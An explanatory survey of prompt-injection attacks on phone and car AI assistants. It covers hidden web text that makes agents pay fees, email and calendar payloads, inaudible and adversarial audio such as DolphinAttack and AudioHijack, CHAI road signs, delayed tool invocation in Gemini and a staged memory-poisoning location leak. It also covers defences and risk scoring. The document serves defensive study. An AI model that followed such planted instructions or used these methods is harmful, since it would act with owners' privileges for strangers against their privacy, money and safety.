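Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it a payment tool that had no spending limit but used no real money, and tried it with 26 language models. Four of them paid the fee on the first site: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two of Meta's Llama models. No model accepted the second site, an imitation of DeBank, when it also had the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the imitation when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

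The sites were in circulation, and the hidden text on the first one worked on some models in a laboratory. Zscaler doesn't identify anyone whose agent paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler thinks it may have come from earlier scams. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports "financial losses", but nothing in Zscaler's findings supports that claim. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated".

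In October 2026, Barracuda described a campaign in which the same email targeted both an employee and the employee's AI assistant, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain. It contained a password-protected attachment that led to malware or the theft of login details, along with a hidden instruction that could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox. An employee who had overlooked the email might then go back to it after reading the summary. Barracuda gave no figure for the size of the campaign, and the account includes no case in which an assistant wrote such a summary.

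The recipient may not need to open an email like this. IDM's *Threat Spotlight* reports an earlier warning from Barracuda about an email that sits in the inbox until the assistant searches old messages for background to another question.

Other emails target the AI systems that screen mail. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 that contained invisible instructions for a language model to classify the email as harmless. In May 2026 the company Sublime Security described phishing emails padded with tiny, unreadable text, including an Adidas newsletter and a whole romance novel. The padding is meant to make the emails seem innocent and contains no instructions. "We did not see it work," one of Sublime's engineers says in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*.

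None of these companies names a phone assistant as the target. The first campaign Zscaler reported targeted agents that help programmers, and the one Barracuda reported targeted assistants that summarise an inbox, with no particular product or device specified. A phone assistant that reads the same inbox could receive the same hidden text, but these reports don't show one following it. Confirmed victims of any kind seem to be rare. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), a post by another security company, put them at a handful in May 2026.

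## Commands delivered through the microphone and the camera

A phone or car also picks up sounds and images from its surroundings. Someone who controls a recording within range of the microphone, or a sign in view of the camera, can try to give the assistant commands without sending the owner a message.

### Ultrasound and the older voice assistants

Hidden voice commands are older than assistants built on language models. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear, to send voice commands to Siri, Google Now, Alexa and other assistants. The commands made an iPhone start a FaceTime call, switched a phone to airplane mode and manipulated the navigation system of an Audi.

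The attack exploits an imperfection in microphones. The attacker takes a recording of a voice command, m(t), and uses it to vary the strength of a tone at an ultrasonic frequency f:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

A perfect microphone would pass on this signal unchanged, and the phone would filter it out because it contains nothing in the range of speech. But a real microphone also adds a small amount of the signal's square:

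s(t)² = ½(1 + m(t))² + ½(1 + m(t))² · cos(4πft)

The second term is still ultrasonic, so the filter removes it. The first term contains m(t) at its normal pitch, with some distortion, so the speech recogniser receives a voice that nobody in the room heard.

A similar attack in *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) worked on an Android phone from more than three metres away and on an Amazon Echo from more than two. A later attack, NUIT, uses ordinary loudspeakers, including those in laptops and cars, according to the University of Texas at San Antonio. Its commands can turn down the phone's volume so that the owner doesn't hear the assistant reply. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) covers EarArray, a 2021 defence that detected inaudible commands with 99% accuracy. EarArray relies on ultrasound fading faster than audible sound.

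In these attacks, the assistant receives an ordinary command and understands it correctly. Its mistake is to assume that the owner spoke it.

### Audio that dictates the model's answer

Some newer assistants use a large audio-language model, which takes in sound directly instead of working from a transcript. Software turns the sound into tokens, or into lists of numbers that do the same job. A recording and the user's request to summarise it therefore reach the model in one sequence, just as a calendar entry and a question about the week do.

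*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AudioHijack, an attack on such models. The attacker alters a recording that the victim later gives the assistant to work on, perhaps a meeting to transcribe or a song to identify. The attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask, but does need the weights of the model or of a closely related one. In practice, the attacker starts from a model whose developer has published its weights.

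The attacker first chooses the answer the model should give, such as a call to the tool that sends email. With the weights, software can calculate which tiny changes to the recording would make that answer more probable. It makes those changes and repeats the calculation thousands of times. In simplified form, it looks for the altered recording x′ that gives the lowest value of

average over c of [−log P(r | x′, c)] + α · D(x′)

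Here r is the attacker's chosen answer and c is a possible request from the user. The first term gets smaller as the answer becomes more probable. D(x′) measures how far the altered recording departs from a natural-sounding version of the original, and α sets the weight given to that departure.

The finished clip makes the model produce the attacker's text. If that text is a tool call, the software around the model runs it like any other. The clip contains no hidden voice, so slowing it down would not reveal a spoken command.

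Chen and colleagues made the clip work whatever the user says by averaging over many requests. They prepared each clip with 100 requests and tested it with 100 different ones. They also found that when an attack failed on a new request, the request had drawn the model's attention away from the clip. Attention is how the model weights different parts of its context as it chooses each token. They therefore added a term to the calculation that favours clips to which the model gives more attention. On one model, Voxtral-Mini, clips prepared for a single request succeeded with other requests between 18% and 65% of the time, while clips prepared for many requests always succeeded more than 77% of the time.

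The changes to the recording imitate the echo of a room. Unlike ultrasound, the echo may be heard, but a listener has no reason to find it suspicious. Chen and colleagues tested the disguise with standard formulas for sound quality, without human listeners. The formulas also compared each clip with a version of the original that already had an echo. The scores were good, but they don't measure how many people would notice something odd.

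### Which results concern commercial services

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models on their own computers. Most had seven to nine billion parameters (the model's numerical weights), and three smaller ones were designed for mobile devices. The average success rates in the paper's abstract range from 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour. The highest and lowest averages both come from tests on only the three models that could use tools. The highest was for making a model run a web search chosen by the attacker. The lowest was for making it read the user's calendar and email the contents to the attacker, partly because Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending.

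Chen and colleagues tested the other five kinds of misbehaviour on all 13 models, and the average success rates ranged from 84% to 94%. One older model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to hijack, with rates of 15% to 42%. The researchers think its small vocabulary of audio tokens left too little room for precise changes.

They then sent clips to three commercial services, one on Microsoft's Azure and two from the French company Mistral. For each kind of misbehaviour they used 50 clips that had already worked on a local model. The success rates were:

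| What the clip made the service do | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that it could not hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood as fact | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Give the user a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Take on another persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

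The first two services run models that Chen and colleagues could also attack locally. Voxtral-Small is a better test of whether a clip works on an unfamiliar model, although it and Voxtral-Mini share the part that processes sound. Its success rates are lower, especially for the phishing link, where the model has to reproduce an exact address. The rates for all three services are higher than an untested clip would achieve, because the clips had all succeeded before.

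Chen and colleagues sent their clips to the services as digital audio, and say that they did not examine integrated platforms or devices. Their experiments therefore did not test the scenario that opens Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos Can Hijack Your AI Voice Chatbot*, in which a video playing in the background hijacks a nearby phone or smart speaker. A loudspeaker, a real room and a phone's microphone would each change the sound, and it is unclear how much of the effect would remain. According to Futurism, Microsoft told IEEE Spectrum that the study tested direct interactions with the model, and that developers can add layers of protection when they build the model into an application.

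A podcast is a more plausible way to deliver an attack if the owner asks an assistant to summarise the file. Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of longer recordings to try to make the smallest model, Gemma-3n, claim that it heard nothing. This worked 97% of the time with a one-minute recording and 58% with a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89%.

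Simple defences did little to stop the attacks. Adding a warning about injected audio to the model's instructions lowered most attack success rates by less than seven percentage points, and asking the model to check its own answer exposed only 28% of attacks. A detector that examined the model's attention found 93% of attacks, but its detection rate fell to 69% when the attacker adjusted the clips to avoid it.

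Images can carry changes of this sort too. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered digital pictures with slight, hard-to-see changes that made models carry out a different task from the one in the user's text. This worked 66.36% of the time on models whose weights the attacker could not access. The attacker must know both the picture and the user's exact request, so the method is less flexible than AudioHijack.

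### How a sign becomes an order

A vehicle's camera captures far more of the street than the attacker controls, and its view changes as the vehicle moves. Faint pixel changes tend to get lost under those conditions. Large, readable words are much less affected, and vision-language models are good at reading them.

Researchers have built experimental driving systems around such models. One of them, DriveLM, gives the model pictures from six cameras and a series of questions, such as what is ahead and whether there is a pedestrian. The model answers in words, finishing with an action such as braking or turning left. The words on a sign in view can influence any of these answers. The model has learned that signs often carry instructions for drivers, which is normally useful, but it cannot reliably tell whether the person who put up a sign had the authority to do so.

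This differs from the better-known trick of putting stickers on a stop sign. A conventional sign classifier picks one label from a fixed list, and the stickers alter the picture so that the wrong label gets the highest score. A person still sees a stop sign with some marks on it. With a planted sign, the model reads the words correctly and its mistake is to obey them. (Graffiti can also serve as the trigger for a backdoor.)

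A better ability to read text doesn't protect a model against planted signs, and may make it more vulnerable. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) found that their signs worked more consistently in new scenes on GPT-4o than on a smaller model, which they attribute to GPT-4o's better text recognition. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also misled GPT-4o, so an attacker could choose a language that few passers-by understand.

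### CHAI's signs for cars and drones

Holding up a sign with an order on it is often not enough to make an AI system obey. In one of Burbano and colleagues' examples, DriveLM correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go, but it drove on when the same word was shown in different colours.

CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", is a method for finding signs that hijack the target model. The attacker can't see the model's weights but knows its operator's instructions, and can send it pictures and read its answers. A language model generates short phrases and uses the target's responses to improve them. A search program then tries combinations of phrases and colours on several pictures of the scene, because the attacker can't know exactly what the camera will capture.

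Burbano and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the driving task, the sign was meant to make DriveLM choose a wrong action, such as moving forward while people were crossing. In the landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the sign was on the crowded one. The third task used CloudTrack, which helps a drone follow a particular object. The planted text in this task was a false label rather than an order, and it made a civilian car look like the police car the drone was searching for.

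The tests used GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with public weights. The table gives the share of pictures for which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer:

| Task and model | With sign, pictures used to design it | With sign, new pictures | No sign, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, GPT-4o | 81.8% | 81.9% | 2.1% |
| DriveLM, InternVL | 54.7% | 51.3% | 33.1% |
| Drone landing, GPT-4o | 72.8% | 71.4% | 0.0% |
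| Drone landing, InternVL | 66.4% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| CloudTrack, GPT-4o | 92.0% | 91.0% | 0.0% |
| CloudTrack, InternVL | 92.5% | 66.5% | 15.0% |

In the driving task, InternVL chose the dangerous action in a third of the new pictures even when they contained no sign (last column), so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the sign caused nearly all the wrong answers.

The sign's wording mattered more than its colours. In the landing task with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase in carefully chosen colours succeeded 6.3% of the time, while well-chosen phrases in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time. Combining well-chosen phrases with carefully chosen colours raised the rate to 72.8%. Burbano and colleagues also fitted a sign to each picture, which raised the rate to 84.4% on those pictures but lowered it to 48.4% on new ones.

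These landing figures come from still pictures. In a separate simulation, the drone flew towards two roofs while its view and the light kept changing. It always chose the safer roof when there was no sign, but landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of flights when there was one.

Burbano and colleagues ran a physical test using a miniature robotic car with a camera on the front. A second robot blocked its path, so the right decision was to stop. They printed a sign telling the car to continue and put it either on the obstacle or off to the side. GPT-4o gave the order to continue for 87.8% of pictures with the sign on the obstacle, 92.5% with it at the side, and 4.3% with no sign. For InternVL, the rates were 54.3%, 42.1%, and 17.4%. These rates count decisions on photographs taken with different lighting and positions, not collisions.

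In its explanations, GPT-4o identified the other vehicle and noted that moving forward could cause a crash, but then mistakenly took the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

### Signs for an unknown question

The CHAI attacker knows the vehicle's task, but the attacker in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) knows at most which model or system is in use, has never tried it and can't hear what the user asks. In the paper's example, a visitor asks a navigation assistant for directions in a shopping centre, and text on a poster or printed bag in view of the camera could send her to the wrong place. This example is closer to how people use a phone's camera than the driving tests are.

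The attacker chooses in advance phrases that vision-language models read reliably and tend to act on. The attacker then picks a place where the model is likely to attend to the text but the text still looks natural to people. In a small preliminary experiment, Ling and colleagues gave models a name and found that the models were more likely to follow text that addressed them by name.

The tests covered ten models answering questions about a scene, planning and navigating. Attack success rates ranged from 70% to 98% in two simulated environments. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, they were above 80%, even with changes in distance and lighting, rotated text and motion blur. These figures cover several kinds of task, so a successful attack may have caused a wrong answer about the scene without changing the vehicle's route.

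### Research models and production cars

These percentages don't measure the chance that a sign will hijack a car on the road, because cars aren't run by GPT-4o and usually have more than a camera to go by. Ling and colleagues write that such models are too slow for safety-critical control, and that driving systems mostly use them for supporting work such as describing the scene. The voice assistants that carmakers sell don't steer or brake either.

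The two models that Burbano and colleagues tested were also general-purpose, with no special training for driving, and are now old. They chose these models because some commercial vehicles and drone controllers let users run such models. They doubt that training on driving data would remove the weakness by itself, but they left that question for later work.

In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models on recordings of real driving and had them predict the car's path over the next three seconds. They then interfered with the models' input in 11 ways, using 250 scenes for each. Six of these imitated bad weather, poor light or motion blur. The other five changed the text prompt, for example by deleting words or adding a direct command from the driver or a confusing conversation between people in the car. One of these five imitated a malicious attacker.

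In most of the weather and lighting tests, the language-based systems held up better than systems without a language model. They remained highly vulnerable to changes in the prompt, despite their training on driving data. But the simulated attacker altered the prompt directly, which in a real car would require access to the software or a microphone connected to the driving model. The test did not include signs for the model to read through a camera, so it doesn't show how a model trained on driving data would respond to one.

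Lidar and radar would help against some signs because they measure the distance to objects and don't read text. An emergency brake that relied on them would probably have stopped the miniature car before it hit the robot in its path. They would be less useful against a false sign that sent a car down the wrong street, because the way ahead would be clear.

How the car uses its sensors also matters. Liao and colleagues' system turns lidar and radar readings into pictures and gives them to the same language model that receives the camera images and the prompt. This gives the model better information, but the model still makes the decision, and GPT-4o followed the sign even when it had identified the danger. A separate planner that could overrule the model would be a stronger safeguard. Neither Burbano and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues tested a planted sign on a full-size production car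 with such a planner, so it is unknown how often one would stop a bad order.

Carmakers can't simply have a driving model ignore all writing. The car would be safe from forged signs, but it might also ignore a roadworker's handwritten sign and drive into the roadworks. Burbano and colleagues point to videos of self-driving cars that struggle to understand people directing traffic with signs.

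## How a planted instruction is triggered and authorised

Once a planted instruction has reached the model's context, it still has to cause an action, and that action has to pass any checks the assistant's maker has built in. The attacker has no rights on the phone, so he can't open apps or read email there. The assistant can do both for the phone's owner, so the attacker only has to make it use the owner's rights for him.

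### The confused deputy

This problem got its name from *The Confused Deputy*, an article by Norm Hardy (1988) about an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and choose the file where it wrote debugging notes. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a company directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer chose the billing file for his debugging notes. He had no permission to write to it, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the notes overwrote the billing records.

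Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from Tymshare and some from the customer, but no way to specify which it was using. Banning the billing file's name would have protected only that file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for his own file, but couldn't pass one for the billing file because he wouldn't have one.

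An AI assistant is in much the same position as the Tymshare compiler. But the Tymshare customer ran the compiler himself, so checking his permissions would have stopped him. On a phone, the owner runs the assistant and the attacker only contributes text. Checking the owner's permissions would not stop the attack, because she is allowed to open her own windows.

Some definitions of a confused deputy therefore exclude this. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) restricts the term to cases where the user lacks the permission, such as an employee who gets an assistant to fetch salaries from a database that he can't open himself. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it whenever injected content manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for an attacker. The BMW team used the term in this broader sense for assistants in cars, and it also fits the attacks on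 phones.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which settles whether to allow that request. When a hijacked assistant calls the tool that opens a window, the call passes authentication because it comes from the owner's assistant, with the owner's credentials. Surapani and colleagues propose also checking, at each tool call, who delegated the authority and where the content that prompted the action came from. An action prompted by a stranger's invitation would fail the check on the content's source.

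Hardy could repair the compiler by keeping its two sources of authority apart. A language model is harder to repair because text from both sources reaches it in one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls such models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage instead of hoping for a complete fix. He also cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's invitation could not open the owner's windows.

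### Why a payload waits for a harmless remark

One way to apply such a rule is to block sensitive tools whenever the assistant has just read text from outside. Google had a safeguard of this kind by late 2023, when Johann Rehberger tested Bard, as Gemini was then called. He reports in *Google Gemini*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that planted instructions could immediately start the tools for flights, hotels and YouTube, but not the one that opened the user's emails and documents.

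The block covered only the turn in which the outside text arrived, but the text was still in the context on the next turn. In Rehberger's test, an email contained an instruction to be carried out at the user's next request. When that request came, the assistant found a document in the user's files and printed it in the chat. The harm was limited because the document stayed in the user's own conversation, and Google had already closed one known route for sending such data out.

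This is delayed tool invocation, and the user's later message is the trigger. The message can be as ordinary as "thanks" or "yes". Software that looks for outside content in the current turn finds only the user's own words. The model, meanwhile, has a context that links her remark to an action, followed by the remark itself. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* explains that Gemini then treats the action as something the user has directly asked for. (Rehberger used the method there to plant a false memory.)

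The remark doesn't authorise anything, but the assistant can't simply ignore short replies. If it asks "Shall I book the table for eight?" and the owner says "yes", her answer is a real order, though its meaning comes entirely from the text before it. A planted instruction also uses earlier text to give a short reply its meaning, but the owner doesn't know about the condition in the invitation.

### From a shared event to an open window

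Nassi and colleagues used this delay in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, their 2025 study of Gemini. The attacker needs the victim's email address, a laptop and roughly the skills of a computing graduate, but doesn't need to know how Gemini works internally. The researchers estimate that an attacker could prepare the attack in less than a day.

The victim's calendar also has to display the attacker's invitation, which is easier to achieve if she already knows him. The study's possible attackers include several people the victim knows, for example a spouse or boss who wants to find out where she is, or a former friend who plans to burgle her flat. The stricter calendar setting accepts invitations only from known senders, but it may put people off because Google warns that other senders may learn they aren't in the owner's contacts.

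In the window attack, the invitation's title held the payload. When the user asked Gemini about his events, the orchestrator started the Calendar agent, which returned the event titles to the orchestrator's context, and Gemini answered as usual. After the user thanked it, the orchestrator started the Home agent, which opened the window. The attack did not break Google's rule that only the orchestrator may start an agent.

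Nassi and colleagues divide the attacks into five threat classes:

- Short-term context poisoning changes what Gemini says or does in the current conversation. The other four classes start with it.
- Long-term memory poisoning plants a note that Gemini reads again in later conversations.
- Tool misuse makes the agent that fetched the payload use another of its own tools. The Calendar agent, for example, fetches the week's events and then deletes one.
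- Automatic agent invocation brings in a different agent, such as the one that controls the home.
- Automatic app invocation opens another app on the phone.

The table lists their 14 scenarios. The last two columns give the risk ratings without and with the defences that they propose.

| Scenario | Threat class | Highest impact | Risk | Risk with proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive or distressing speech | Short-term context | Moderate | High | Low |
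| Spam | Short-term context | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Phishing | Short-term context | Critical | Very high | Medium |
| Disinformation | Long-term memory | Negligible | Low | Very low |
| Deleting or adding meetings | Tool misuse | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Opening windows | Agent invocation | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Turning on the boiler | Agent invocation | Moderate | High | Low |
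| Switching lights | Agent invocation | Moderate | High | Low |
| Downloading a file | App invocation | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Locating the user | App invocation | Moderate | High | Low |
| Streaming video of the user | App invocation | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details | App invocation | Severe | Very high | Medium |
| Stealing emails | App invocation | Critical | Critical | Medium |
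| A worm | App invocation | Critical | Critical | Medium |

Nassi and colleagues say they demonstrated all 14 on video, but they describe their own experiments for only 11. They infer that phishing is possible from the spam test, in which Gemini recommended a crowdfunding project with a link that could equally have led to a fraudulent site. They rely on Rehberger's earlier work for disinformation, and they explain how a worm could spread but don't describe one that did.

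The last six scenarios depend on Gemini's Utilities agent, which can open apps and web addresses on Android. An app it opens has its own permissions. Zoom already had permission to use the phone's camera, so Gemini only had to open a link to the attacker's meeting for Zoom to start streaming video of the user.

When the browser opened the attacker's web page, the attacker's server received the phone's internet address, which gives an approximate location. The page could also start a download. In another test, Gemini put the titles of six meetings into the web address, so the server received those too. Nassi and colleagues call this move from Gemini to another app "on-device lateral movement". It works only on Android because it depends on how Android lets one app open another.

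The researchers attacked only their own accounts and devices, including the window, boiler and lights. An owner can easily reverse all three effects once she notices them, but if she is away, the boiler may run for days.

### How the study scores the risk

To rate each scenario, Nassi and colleagues adapted a method from a car security standard. They score the likelihood of an attack on six factors, each from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack, and take the average:

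| Factor | Most of the attacks | Phishing | With the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 3 | 1 (a cluster of graphics processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 2 | 1 (someone with a PhD in AI) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 2 | 0 (how the defences work inside) |
| Preparation time | 3 (under a day) | 3 | 0 (several months) |
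| User interaction | 2 (a common request) | 0 (the victim must supply details) | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.17 | 1.17 |

Most of the attacks have an average score of (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5. An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". Phishing also requires the victim to type in a password or card number, so its score for user interaction falls to 0. This lowers its average to 13/6, or about 2.2, which counts as "likely".

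They then rate the impact on the victim's finances, daily life, safety and privacy, and use only the worst of the four ratings. For the open window, the financial impact is negligible and the operational impact minor. The safety impact is severe because a burglar could climb in, and the privacy impact is critical because someone could photograph the owner at home. The overall impact is therefore critical, and in a table of likelihood against impact, "very likely" and "critical" give a critical risk.

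The boiler attack has a minor financial and operational impact, no privacy impact, and a moderate safety impact. It is rated "very likely" with a "moderate" impact, so its risk is high. Phishing has a critical impact, like the window attack, but it is less likely, so its risk is very high rather than critical.

Nassi and colleagues conclude that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, although their list puts ten of the 14, or 71%, in that range. In their ratings, "very likely" means that an attack is easy to carry out. None of the six factors covers how many people would want to attack a given owner, and the researchers don't report how often Gemini followed the planted instructions. Google, by contrast, had rated Rehberger's memory attack low in both likelihood and impact.

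Google's response to the study, which Nassi and colleagues print, calls the techniques "theoretical", although the tests ran on the assistant the public was using. Google says it extended user confirmations for sensitive actions, handled suspicious web addresses more strictly and improved the classifiers meant to detect injected instructions. It then reran the original attacks with many variations. On its blog, Google presents these measures as layers on top of adversarial training, which is meant to make the model itself harder to mislead.

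The study's lower ratings assume different defences, which Nassi and colleagues proposed themselves. These defences would keep the agents' contexts separate, limit how many tools run in succession, and check inputs and outputs with fixed rules. The assistant would also ask the user before taking an action prompted by outside content, and would compare its planned actions with what it would have done without that content. An attacker would then need the resources in the table's last column, and the average falls to 7/6, or about 1.17. That counts as "unlikely", which lowers the window's rating to medium and the boiler's to low.

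These figures are judgements about what an attacker would need, and the result is close to the upper limit of "unlikely", which is 1.2. If one factor scored one point more, the average would be 1.33 and the window would again be rated a high risk.

### What a spoken "yes" proves

Both Google's fixes and the researchers' proposals depend partly on asking the owner for confirmation. Nassi and colleagues warn that designers can't rely on users to make up for a system's weaknesses. In June 2026, SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* reported that a user had satisfied a confirmation check in Gemini without understanding what he was approving, and that Google had since fixed the problem.

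Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, one of the three researchers behind the calendar study, worked out how to do this by trial and error. His finding casts doubt on the study's lower ratings, which assume that an attack takes months of preparation and a cluster of processors, though Google's defences were not exactly the set the study had scored. According to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*, Google repaired the flaw in November 2025 by improving its content classifier. A better classifier stops more planted text before it can influence a conversation, but it doesn't make a user's "yes" better evidence of consent.

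Yair's attack arrived through notifications. On Android, Gemini can read out incoming messages on request, so anyone who could send the phone's owner a text, WhatsApp or Slack message could insert text into Gemini's context.

The planted text could do harm without calling a tool. It could make Gemini announce a fake message and attribute it to one of the owner's real contacts, such as a request from her manager to upload her documents. SafeBreach thinks people are most likely to ask for spoken notifications when they aren't holding the phone, for example while driving. The Hacker News, a security news site, found no evidence that anyone had used the technique outside the research. It says owners can stop Gemini from reading notifications by disconnecting its Utilities app or turning off a permission on the phone.

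A recorded "yes" to a confirmation request proves only that the microphone picked up the word at a certain moment. The word could have come from a passenger or a recording. Even if the owner said it, she may have misheard the question, or the question may not have described the action that followed. A tap on a button marked "Open the bedroom window" is better evidence because the owner can read the request as she approves it, although people also tap without reading.

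People are more likely to answer carelessly when they are talking to an assistant. According to SafeBreach, Gemini automatically opens the microphone after it asks a question, so the owner's next words count as her reply. Unlike someone holding the phone, a driver can't stop to look at the screen. She has to judge by ear, and a quick "yes" may seem the safest way to end an odd exchange and get back to watching the road.

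Asking users to approve more actions would not necessarily help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of AI agents that work with computer files, examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched to automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in one session. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. (Some reports fell into both groups.) These users were at computers and had time to read the requests, which drivers and phone users may not have.

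*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that a request for approval should restate what the user wanted, cover one exact action, explain its consequence and let the user check the request's claims. The consequence can depend on earlier steps. Listing the day's meetings and opening a web page are each harmless alone, but in the calendar study the two together sent the meetings to a stranger. A user who approved each step separately might never have seen the problem.

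Before opening the window, the assistant could usefully ask, "A calendar invitation from someone outside your contacts asks me to open the bedroom window. Shall I?" The owner then learns that the idea came from someone else, which is what she most needs to know. The assistant can ask this only if it has kept a record of where the text came from. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should compose the question from the tool call, because a model that has read the payload might word it in the attacker's favour.

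A driver would still have to take in a long question in traffic, and SafeBreach reports no trial of how well drivers understand such questions. Nassi and colleagues suggest a countdown with a cancel button as a last resort, but a driver who can't look at the screen may not notice it. A driver who says "yes" by mistake can switch the lights off again, but can't take back emails once an attacker has them. The assistant could therefore hold requests with irreversible effects until the car has stopped, as some of Tesla's voice commands work only in Park.

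## What a hijacked assistant can do in a car

The assistants in today's cars don't steer or brake, so an attacker who hijacks one would have to do harm through conveniences such as the heating, the phone and the navigation. In February 2026, Stappen and colleagues proposed AgentHeLLM, a framework that helps engineers work out what that harm could be and list the possible attacks on a design before anyone tries them.

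### Seven interests at risk

Security guides for AI agents often classify threats by the technical part involved. For example, a guide by the security organisation OWASP has a category called "memory poisoning". Stappen and colleagues object that this name doesn't identify the potential harm to the victim. A false note in an assistant's memory could leak the car's location, frighten the driver or bias the assistant's recommendations, and an engineer who looked only for leaks would miss the other two. They therefore classify what an attacker harms separately from how the attack works.

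They start with the possible victims, including the people in the car, the driver's contacts, other road users and the companies behind the car and its services. They identify seven interests of the driver and passengers, inspired by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and ordered by severity. The table gives their example for each. The last column, which is not from their analysis, lists what the assistant would need for the attack to work.

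| Interest | Example of an attack | What the assistant would need |
|---|---|---|
| Life and bodily health | It bombards the driver with questions on a motorway | A voice |
| Mental and emotional well-being | It falsely warns that the engine is about to fail | A voice |
| Privacy and personal data | It sends the car's location to a stranger in warm weather | Memory, location and a way to send data |
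| Knowledge, thought and belief | It recommends unsafe routes | Navigation |
| Material and economic resources | It runs the heating until an electric car's battery is empty | Climate control |
| Reputation and dignity | It mentions a psychiatrist's appointment in front of colleagues | Calendar and a voice |
| Social relationships and trust | It asks the driver's family for $10,000 in her name | Contacts and messages |

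None of these attacks needs access to the steering or brakes. The first threatens the driver's life using only the assistant's speech. These are illustrations rather than tests, so they don't show how easily an attacker could make a real assistant do any of this.

### How a payload arrives and what activates it

The other half of AgentHeLLM is a map of the system. Some points on the map are actors, which can process information and respond to it, such as the car's assistant, another company's agent or the driver. The others are data stores, such as the calendar, the contacts, the messages and the assistant's long-term memory. Four kinds of link join them:

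- Read: an actor takes data from a store.
- Write: an actor puts data into a store.
- Communicate: an actor starts a conversation with another actor.
- Respond: an actor replies in a conversation that the other actor has already started.

An attack needs a route for the payload, which Stappen and colleagues call the poison path. It may also need a trigger path, a way to make the victim read the payload or open a conversation that can deliver it.

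The location attack in the table uses a rule planted in the assistant's long-term memory. The rule tells the assistant to send the car's GPS position to an outside address when the temperature rises above 25°C. The paper gives this rule in one line, but its general model of a poisoned memory suggests how the attack could unfold:

1. The attacker sends the driver a message containing the payload. It sits in a data store and does nothing.
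2. The driver asks for her messages. The assistant reads them, and the payload enters its context.
3. The payload makes the assistant write the rule into its memory.
4. On a later drive, another request makes the assistant read its memory, which puts the rule back into its context.
5. The assistant checks the temperature and, if it is above 25°C, sends the position.

The attacker's text passes through the messages and the memory to the assistant. The stored text has no effect until the driver's two requests cause the assistant to read it. The payload also includes a temperature condition, which could make the leak hard to trace, since a mechanic who tested the car in a cool garage would see nothing wrong.

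A trigger path can itself be an attack. If the driver never asks for her messages, the attacker might send something else to make her do so, and that second attack may need a trigger of its own. Stappen and colleagues built an open-source tool that searches a map for such combinations and ranks them by cost:

cost of a step = cost of delivering the payload + cost of opening a channel + cost of getting the victim to read it

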